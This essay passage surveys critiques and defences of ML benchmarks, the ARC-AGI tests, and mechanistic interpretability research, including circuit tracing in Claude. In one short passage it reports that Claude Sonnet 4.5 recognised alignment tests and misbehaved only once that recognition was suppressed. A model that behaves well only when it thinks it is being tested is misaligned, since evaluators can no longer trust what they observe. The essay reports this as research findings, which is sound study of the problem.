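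But those methods may have faded because they were worse at tasks people cared about, and a benchmark ought to reveal that. To show that the field lost something, a critic needs to find ideas that scored badly but turned out to be valuable.

In *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (2026), Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues think benchmarks impose an "exaptation tax" on ideas whose value nobody can see yet. (One of the colleagues is Norvig, who had defended statistical models against Chomsky.) The term comes from biology, where an exaptation is a trait that evolved for one purpose and later serves another. Small bones in the mammalian ear, for instance, once formed part of the jaw. Ideas can change purpose in the same way, but only if somebody preserves them in the meantime.

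Neural networks are one of their examples. Around 2000, support vector machines did better on benchmarks, and most researchers moved to them. Neural networks became the stronger method only when they could be trained on far more data and on graphics chips built for video games. Another example is the 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. The paper did not claim to beat existing methods, and one reviewer thought it "may not yet be quite strong enough" for the conference.

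Like Flexner's story about radio, these examples are limited as evidence because they include only ideas that survived. The conference accepted the 2014 paper, which became one of the most cited in the field. Measuring how much benchmarks hold back new ideas would require knowing which ideas were abandoned, and nobody has a list of those. The history of neural networks also partly supports the use of benchmarks. In 2012 three researchers with an unfashionable method entered the ImageNet competition and won by so much that the rest of the field had to take notice. Without a shared test, they might have spent years arguing for their method.

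Lotfi and colleagues accept much of this and say that benchmarking was not a mistake, but they want some conferences and long-term funding to be open to work that nobody can yet compare on a leaderboard. Their argument applies even to a perfectly accurate test, because researchers would still have a score to raise. They quote Benjamin Recht, who says machine learning "fixates on goals where hill climbing is possible". Explaining how a network works often brings no immediate gain in accuracy, so such a field is likely to neglect it.

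### Hardt's defence

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, lists most of these complaints in his essay on the science of benchmarks and writes, "All of this is true." He thinks the critics have made their case, but that the scientific case for benchmarks needs work. Statisticians recommend locking test data away. Machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet and tuned their models against it for years, which should have made the results worthless. Yet progress on ImageNet carried over to other tasks for most of a decade. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and explains their success by arguing that they can rank models reliably even when the scores themselves are unreliable.

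The best evidence comes from Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They built a new ImageNet test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website and period, paid workers to check the labels using the original instructions, and chose 10,000 images. Then they tested dozens of existing models on the new set.

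| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Every model lost a lot of accuracy, usually between 11 and 14 points, but the order hardly changed. A straight line fits the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

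Because the slope is greater than 1, the better models lost slightly less accuracy. If researchers had merely been fitting their models to the old test images, the later models, which came after more years of tuning, should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues think the new images were a little harder, and they could recover the original scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidates. So Goodhart's law had much less effect here than one would expect after ten years of fierce competition. A claim that a model had beaten people at recognising images would be less secure, since the score depended heavily on how researchers chose the pictures.

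Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, tried a much bigger change. Their dataset has 1,000 categories with 1,000 images each, like the standard ImageNet competition set, but none of the categories are in ImageNet. A program picked images from the web whose captions resembled the category's definition, and nobody checked the labels. Many are therefore wrong, and the best model reaches only about 50% accuracy, compared with about 85% on ImageNet. They trained six well-known model designs from 2012 to 2022 from scratch on this dataset, with the same tuning budget for each. The six ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, and each improved on its predecessors by about as much as it had there.

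The order was also nearly the same on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories such as frogs and trucks. Only the top two designs may have switched places, and their scores were too close to tell. Using CIFAR-10 in more than 15,000 papers was less reckless than it looks, because a design that did best on it usually did best elsewhere too.

Salaudeen and Hardt suggest that ImageNot could have led the field to the same improvements if it had been the benchmark all along, but this goes further than their evidence. All six designs are successful convolutional networks that people developed for ImageNet. The experiment shows that these designs keep their order on different data, but not whether some abandoned method would have beaten them if researchers had spent ten years on ImageNot, which is what Koch and Peterson would want to know. The agreement between datasets also has limits.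 On several practical image tasks, the newer ImageNet designs bring little gain, and changes suited to the task can help more.

Still, these experiments are strong evidence against the claim that benchmarks are poor measures, at least for image recognition. They don't show whether anyone learned how the networks recognise images. ResNet-152 beats VGG-19 on all these datasets, but that alone doesn't explain what either network does with a picture.

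### Why rankings became less reliable

Hardt thinks language models have weakened his own defence in three ways. Their training data is often secret, and some models have had much more practice than others on material like the test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) distinguishes such practice from training on leaked test questions. Unlike a student who memorises a stolen exam, one who works through a hundred similar exams hasn't cheated, but her mark will still be misleading if the other students had never seen an exam of that kind. The effect can be large. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, old and new models follow the same scaling law on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, once the researchers adjust for this preparation.

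Language models can also attempt almost any task, so a typical benchmark now combines many tasks into one ranking. Hardt compares this to an election, in which the tasks are voters, and elections have well-known paradoxes. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks out of three, and the organisers rank models by their average place. A wins. Then two weaker models, C and D, enter:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average place |
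|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 1st | 4th | 2.0 |
| B | 2nd | 2nd | 1st | 1.67 |
| C | 3rd | 3rd | 2nd | 2.67 |
| D | 4th | 4th | 3rd | 3.67 |

Now B wins, although A's and B's answers are the same as before. Averaging the scores instead of the places avoids this problem, but then the result depends on how the organisers scale each task. Hardt says that the more varied the tasks are, the more sensitive the ranking is to such irrelevant changes.

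His remaining worry is about using models to judge other models. Researchers have started doing this as models overtake the people who evaluate them, but model judges tend to favour their own answers. Statisticians can correct for this bias with a small number of reliable human judgements. But when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human judgements would.

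For unequal preparation Hardt has a remedy, which is to give every model the same practice before the test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried it with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They measured how well two benchmarks agree about the models with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked opposite ways) / all pairs

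Before any extra training, the average τ was 0.52, meaning that two benchmarks agreed on average about which model was better in about 76% of pairs of models, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers then trained each model briefly on practice material for each benchmark, producing 1,464 trained versions. The average τ rose to 0.76, or about 88% agreement, with increases for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports similar gains from a version of the method that needs no separate practice material.

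This is impressive, though none of the 61 models had more than 14 billion parameters, so none was near the frontier. The method also measures potential, and someone who wants to use a model without training it further may care more about how well its developers have already prepared it.

The remedy also casts doubt on whether the benchmarks measure the specific abilities they are named after. After the extra training, a single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, compared with 70% before. The benchmarks covered mathematics, medicine and common sense, yet their scores agreed closely and hardly distinguished one ability from another. Some of this may be due to the choice of models, since the largest had about 200 times as many parameters as the smallest and larger models tend to be better at everything. But if Zhang and colleagues are right, a score on a medical benchmark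 may be a good guide to a model's general ability while revealing little about its knowledge of medicine in particular.

### A benchmark with a theory behind it

Researchers can keep replacing worn-out tests with harder ones. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, mentions a proof that progress can stall after a few rounds if organisers just keep collecting examples that defeat the current models. The software engineer François Chollet has also released harder tests as models improved, but he started from a theory of what they should measure.

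Chollet argued in 2019 that skill is a bad measure of intelligence, because a developer can buy skill at any one task with enough built-in knowledge or practice. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Without its weights and technical details, his formula says that when a system reaches a given level of skill at a task, its intelligence depends on

how far it had to generalise / (built-in knowledge + experience)

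averaged over many tasks. By this standard Deep Blue did badly, since its programmers had supplied most of what it knew about chess.

Chollet's test, ARC, tries to limit how much a solver can rely on prior knowledge and experience. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require no language and only "core knowledge", such as the idea of an object. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 Leaderboard*, the first version measured basic fluid intelligence, while ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, also tests efficiency. Models reached high scores on both much sooner than many people expected. An early version of o3 scored 87.5% on the first in December 2024, using a great deal of computation. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, a post by the blogger ddxgz, describes the second as almost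 saturated by March 2026.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small games without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and scores higher by using fewer actions. Chollet (2026) reported that people could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1%.

According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. Scores this low could have had many causes, so ARC Prize, which runs the tests, reviewed 160 recordings of the two models playing. A common failure was that a model correctly saw what one action did but drew the wrong conclusion about how the whole game worked. This is a modest explanation, but ARC Prize could not have found it from the scores alone.

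By late 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had almost solved ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two setups. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the other, it also keeps OpenAI's hidden record of its reasoning from one move to the next, and the system compresses long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Written notes only | With hidden reasoning kept |
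|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

Changing the arrangement is close to an intervention in Woodward's sense. The model stayed the same and its score rose by at least 36 points, so many of its failures in the standard arrangement must have come from losing track of its own thinking rather than from being unable to work out the games. The comparison doesn't isolate one cause, because the compression changed at the same time. It also shows how uninformative a single number can be, since "Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3" could be 17.5% or 99.9%.

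ARC Prize also learned from its mistaken expectation that AI systems would need many more actions than people, even in games they solved. At maximum effort and with its hidden reasoning kept, Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize could not have discovered this with a benchmark that wasn't built around a theory, because nobody would have had a reason to count actions.

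Astra is still not clearly intelligent by Chollet's definition. The denominator of his fraction includes all of a system's earlier experience, but the test counts only the actions it takes during the games. OpenAI has not published everything that Astra trained on, so outsiders can't work out how much earlier experience it had. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress but not artificial general intelligence.

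The recordings show that Astra invented a compact shorthand in its notes for where things were and which moves to make next. When ARC Prize let it write programs, it built a separate set of tools for each game, and for one maze game it wrote code that checked its predictions against what happened. Another system, Tycho, is designed to build a working model of a game as a program, test it and then use it to plan. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, Tycho scored 100% on the public games in July 2026. This result suggests that building and testing an explicit model is enough for games like these.

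Astra's notes make it plausible that it plays in the same way, but it wrote them in the standard arrangement, where it scored at most 62.7%. It did far better when it could also rely on reasoning that ARC Prize could not read.

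## Whether trained networks can be explained

The people who build a network can record every number inside it, during training and afterwards, even when outsiders cannot read its reasoning. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that networks are hard to explain because they are complex, not because their workings are hidden. Understanding is a realistic aim for AI research only if someone can turn those numbers into an explanation that a person can follow. Researchers have come close to doing this completely for one small network.

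### Adding on a clock face

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. This means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network learned from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

They found that the network turns each number into an angle, as a clock does with hours. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because 300° plus 90° is 390°, which is the same direction as 30°. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with a slide rule, which adds by placing lengths end to end and cannot wrap around.

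The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine. For a number *a* the angle is *wa*, where *w* is 360° × *k*/113 for some whole number *k*. It then combines two angles using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

On an ordinary clock, where *w* is 30°, adding 10 and 3 works like this:

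1. The number 10 becomes (0.5, −0.866), and 3 becomes (0, 1).
2. The first identity gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866, and the second gives −0.866 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30°.
3. Each possible answer *c* gets the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which another identity produces from the numbers in step 2. The answer 1 scores 1, while 2 scores 0.866 and 7 scores −1. The highest score wins.

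With 113 numbers and only one circle, the right answer would score 1 and the runner-up 0.998. The network therefore uses five circles, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6.

### Removing the rest of the network

A pattern inside a network may play no part in producing its answers, so Nanda and colleagues checked by changing the network and measuring its loss. Lower loss is better, and guessing evenly among the 113 possible answers gives a loss of 4.73. If the explanation is right, only ten directions in the network's internal activity should matter, a cosine and a sine for each of the five circles.

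| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of its 512 neurons with simple trigonometric formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions | 0.00000012 |
| Remove only the ten directions | 5.27 |

Removing the parts of the network that should be irrelevant under the explanation improved its performance, and removing the parts that should be essential made it perform worse than guessing. These results are much stronger evidence for the explanation than a good fit to the network's answers.

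Explaining the network also exposed learning that its test scores did not show. The network memorised its training examples within about 1,400 passes through the data, but its accuracy on new sums stayed low until roughly the 10,000th pass, when it rose sharply. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking". Nanda and colleagues deleted either the five frequencies or everything else at each stage of training, and found that the rotation method had been forming gradually for thousands of passes while the test loss stayed flat. The jump came when training removed the memorised answers.

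### Clocks, pizzas and powers

The same explanation does not hold for all similar networks. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two small transformers to add modulo 59. One used rotations. In the other, they held the attention component fixed, which made it hard for the network to multiply its inputs together in the way the identities require. This network also put numbers on circles, but then averaged the points for the two inputs.

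On the ordinary clock, the point halfway between 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.067), at an angle of 15°. That is half the angle of the answer, 1, which is at 30°, so the midpoint's direction gives the answer. Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza algorithm, because the possible answers divide the inside of the circle into slices. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock, because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums are different. To get around this, the network uses several circles that arrange the numbers differently. When the researchers left it only one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% with three.

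The second network was less confident about numbers that were nearly opposite, as it should have been if it used this algorithm. With one circle isolated, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its outputs and the rotation formula for about 75%. Changing a network's width or the strength of its attention could switch it from one algorithm to the other, and some networks used neither.

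*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that these networks share a single, more abstract algorithm. Both descriptions could be right, just as "it compares numbers and moves them" describes both of van Rooij's sorting procedures. But a reader could not tell from the abstract description alone that only one of the networks has trouble with opposite numbers.

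Networks also learned multiplication modulo a prime, but they seemed to use every frequency at once, and researchers suspected an algorithm that would be harder to interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this appearance to the mathematical tool the researchers were using. Modulo 7, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add their positions in this list, 2 and 3, and look up the fifth entry, which is 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. When researchers order the numbers by power instead of size, they can see that the network is adding on a circle again. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same identities in an image-generating model that adds numbers shown as pictures.

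The multiplication result is encouraging because a network that had seemed inexplicable had a short explanation. But someone had to know the right mathematics first, as Liu and colleagues had to know to look for force in their planetary networks. Small networks can also be hard to explain. The addition network has been explained despite having more than 200,000 numerical settings, while *AlgZoo*, an online post from January 2026, presented networks with fewer than 1,500 that nobody had yet interpreted.

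### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Nobody chose the skills of a commercial language model for being easy to explain. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic was then selling. A single neuron in such a model often responds to several unrelated things, so they used a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, to find more meaningful parts:

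1. They trained a substitute for the model's neurons, made of 30 million units called features. Few features are active at once, and many correspond to something people recognise, such as Texas or a rhyme.
2. For a given prompt, they added corrections wherever the substitute differed from the real model, and copied the model's attention patterns without trying to explain them.
3. They traced how features strengthened or weakened one another on the way to the answer, dropped the unimportant ones and grouped similar ones by hand.
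4. They then suppressed or activated these features in the real model to see whether its output changed as the diagram predicted.

The model answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The diagram shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which help to activate features for Austin, so the answer is not purely memorised. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using two routes at once.

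The model adds 36 and 59 by two routes. One adds a number near 36 to a number near 60 and gets a number near 92. The other handles only the last digits and has a stored entry for 6 and 9 that gives 5. Together they give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The diagram for that prompt contained the same two routes.

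Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, and learned to do arithmetic through a separate process. The same may have happened in Mitchell's grid puzzles.

The features for adding 6 and 9 were also active on text that no arithmetic test would cover. In one case, the model had to predict the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced these features with the ones for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

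Another result suggests that the model sometimes plans words ahead. When given a line of verse ending in "grab it", the model activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before starting the next line. The researchers then activated features for a planned word in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that its method gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts tried. The researchers chose the published examples because they worked, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Satisfaction is also a risky measure, because people can feel they understand something when they don't, as Keil's work on helicopters and bicycles suggests. The researchers did, however, fix their groupings of features before testing them. Some interventions had to be several times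 stronger than the model's normal activity, and others failed. Activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model decline a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan. The experiments are good evidence that particular features affect particular answers, but much weaker evidence that the diagrams are complete.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording had already shown how such experiments can mislead. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they applied the methods of brain research to a simulated 1970s chip, whose workings engineers understand completely. They removed its roughly 3,500 transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still run each of three video games. Nearly half the removals stopped all three games and nearly half had no effect, but some stopped only one. Those transistors do small, general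 jobs that only one of the games relies on, but a neuroscientist might conclude from the results that the chip had a transistor for *Donkey Kong*.

This is a serious warning for interpretability, which uses some of the same methods. Biecek and colleagues point out that removing part of a network to see what goes wrong follows the same logic as studying brain damage, and that reading a network's internal activity resembles recording from single brain cells.

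But removing a part shows only that the system needs it. Nanda and colleagues also kept only the parts included in their explanation, and the network still worked. The theory of the *Donkey Kong* transistor would fail that test, because a chip made only of the transistors that only one game needs could not run anything. The Claude diagrams have not passed it either, since they rely on corrections and attention patterns that nobody has explained.

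### When several explanations fit

Even this test may not identify a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained tiny networks on logical functions such as "exactly one of these two inputs is true". A network could compute this by checking that at least one input is true but not both, or by checking whether only the first is true or only the second is. The researchers searched exhaustively for explanations of a network and found many. Several subsets of its units could each reproduce its behaviour without the others, and each subset could be interpreted as several different logical circuits. More than one algorithm also passed tests in which the researchers changed the network's internal values.

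The number of competing explanations may partly reflect how small the task is. Two true-or-false inputs allow only four cases, which leaves few ways to test rival explanations against each other, whereas an explanation of Nanda's network must hold for 12,769 sums. But a larger network also has more parts from which to build rival explanations. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* describes such a dispute over networks that learned to combine permutations, in which one group extended the rotation explanation and later work challenged it.

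Méloux and colleagues ask whether an explanation has to be unique. Someone who only wants to control a network doesn't need a unique explanation, as long as the competing explanations agree about the effects of every change she might make. Someone who wants to know how the network works has more reason to worry, because she would have no evidence for choosing one explanation over another.

Nguyen also raises the possibility that many networks have no short description that people could understand. Their computations would then be of Marr's second type. The study of Claude gives this some support, since Lindsey and colleagues call the "massive complexity" behind even simple answers their most consistent finding.

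### Explaining how networks learn

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), by Timothy Lillicrap and Kording, suggests explaining a trained network through its design, its objective and the rule by which it learns. For a network that learns to recognise objects, these fit in fewer than a hundred lines of code, while the trained network has millions of parameters. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that brains will also be easier to understand through their rules for learning and development.

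The training code is shorter than the trained network and, together with the data and the random starting values, determines it. But this explains very little about the network, just as a printout of a chess program determines the program's moves but explains very little about them. Zhong and colleagues trained two networks on the same task, and small differences in design produced different algorithms, which nobody could have predicted by reading the code. Explaining a network by how it learned therefore requires a theory of what training will produce.

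Simon and colleagues think such a theory is emerging. They call it "learning mechanics", because it describes how a network's settings move during training in something like the way that physics describes moving objects. Part of their evidence is that mathematicians can solve some simplified networks exactly. The simplest has two settings, *a* and *b*, and multiplies its input by both. Suppose the correct multiplier is *s*, and training reduces the squared error ½(*s* − *ab*)² in very small steps. If *a* and *b* start equal, their product *q* changes at the rate

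d*q*/d*t* = 2*q*(*s* − *q*)

*q* grows slowly while it is small, because its growth rate depends on its size, then rises quickly and levels off at *s*. If *q* starts at 0.001, it reaches half of *s* at time 3.5 when *s* is 1, and at time 6.2 when *s* is 0.5. So the network learns strong patterns earlier than weak ones, and learns each one rather suddenly after a long wait. The equation also predicts the effect of other changes. For example, if *q* started ten times smaller with *s* at 1, it would reach the halfway point at 4.6 instead of 3.5.

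Simon and colleagues say no general solvable model yet exists for networks that are deep and also learn nonlinear relationships, as real networks do. Engineers routinely measure how steeply loss falls as a model grows, but no one can calculate this from first principles. The theory has helped with choosing training settings for large models, but it does not yet explain why a language model gives a particular answer. Simon and colleagues expect to leave much of that to interpretability research, which they compare to biology, and they compare their own theory to physics.

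They also answer the objection that AI will understand itself before people do. In April 2026 they thought that AI was unlikely to suddenly solve deep learning theory on its own, and that breakthroughs would more probably come from people working with AI. That autumn's mathematical results make this less certain. They also argue that people who want to oversee AI systems will need a theory that people can understand, and this reply holds up better.

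### Full understanding or useful understanding

Interpretability researchers disagree about how much explanation to aim for. Neel Nanda, who had reverse-engineered the addition network, went on to lead a team at Google DeepMind that gave up on explaining whole networks. Its late 2025 post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describes the team's shift over the previous year towards problems that bear directly on safety. The team now measures its progress on "proxy tasks", tests chosen so that success would be evidence of progress towards the final goal.

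The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which find features in a network's activity and are related to the method used on Claude. It judged the autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed that activity using few features, but later could not say what a better score had meant. It had also predicted that a classifier built from understandable features would handle unfamiliar data better, but this was mostly false.

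The team's favourite example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared never to misbehave in the company's alignment tests, but it was recognising that they were tests. When researchers identified and subtracted the pattern of internal activity associated with this recognition, the rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. This simple method required knowing only one fact about the model, without explaining the rest of it. Nanda (2025) notes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that it worked better than more complex methods.

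Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, replied in December with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares pragmatic methods to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time. Gao compares full understanding to using a debugger, which shows programmers mistaken assumptions they didn't know they were making. Gao also expects that knowing why a method works will remain useful when models change.

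As evidence of progress, Gao cites a 2022 explanation of a simple behaviour in a language model. That explanation involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out the network's other main component. Gao's group can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. Gao admits that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because the group trained new models designed to be easier to interpret. Gao also says that every existing method still scores zero on the strictest available tests, and that full understanding may be impossible.

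One commenter thinks trained networks can't be explained because they contain too much detail, much as Hendrycks and Hiscott argued. To answer even one question about a network with certainty, researchers would have to show that nothing outside the part they studied changes the answer. When researchers remove one part of a network, other parts sometimes compensate, which makes the results harder to interpret.

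A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had chosen only work likely to pay off within ten years. This is Flexner's argument about radio, and it has the same weakness. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements.

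The disagreement was still open in 2026. In April, Simon and colleagues described the field as split into an ambitious and a pragmatic camp, and researchers were still holding workshops on ambitious interpretability that year. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* calls the DeepMind approach "quietly broken" and objects to judging the work by a chosen safety measure.

In some ways this repeats the dispute over benchmarks, within the field that set out to explain what benchmarks leave out. Both camps want scores, but the pragmatic camp's tests measure whether a finding helps with a task, while Gao's measure whether an explanation is true of the network. A method can do well on the first kind of test and badly on the second, as subtracting a pattern from Sonnet 4.5 probably would. DeepMind's choice is reasonable for someone who values understanding as a means to safety, especially if time is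 short, but it gives much less to someone who wants to know how these systems think.

### From one network to intelligence

Explaining one network can help explain others. Biecek and colleagues mention induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and make the model more likely to predict whatever followed it. Researchers described them in small models such as GPT-2, and they remain relevant to GPT-4, while the benchmarks that GPT-2 mastered are obsolete.

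Simon and colleagues review evidence of further similarities among networks. As language models improve, their internal representations become more like those of models trained on images. Image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. If networks tend to find the same solutions, perhaps because the data have a structure that any good learner would find, then researchers could learn something about learning in general by studying a few networks. They might also learn something about people from the structure of the text that language models train on, since people wrote it. But the apparent convergence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity, and the addition networks did not converge on one algorithm even though their task was simple.

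The link to human intelligence is weaker still. Brains and image networks both contain units that respond to edges, but researchers dispute how much further the resemblance goes. Nanda's network shows that rotation is one way to add on a circle. This is a fact about the task, just as the Edmonton programs' solution was a fact about Berliner's endgame, and it gives no reason to think that people multiply cosines to work out what time it will be in three hours.

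A network can provide a hypothesis to test on people. Like Claude, many people know from memory that 6 and 9 make 15. Some of them may also add 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit, even if they would say they carried the 1. The two methods can lead to different mistakes. Someone who adds in columns and forgets to carry will answer 85, but has no similar reason to answer 105. Someone whose rough estimate is off could answer 85 or 105, so psychologists could look for both errors when people add in a hurry.
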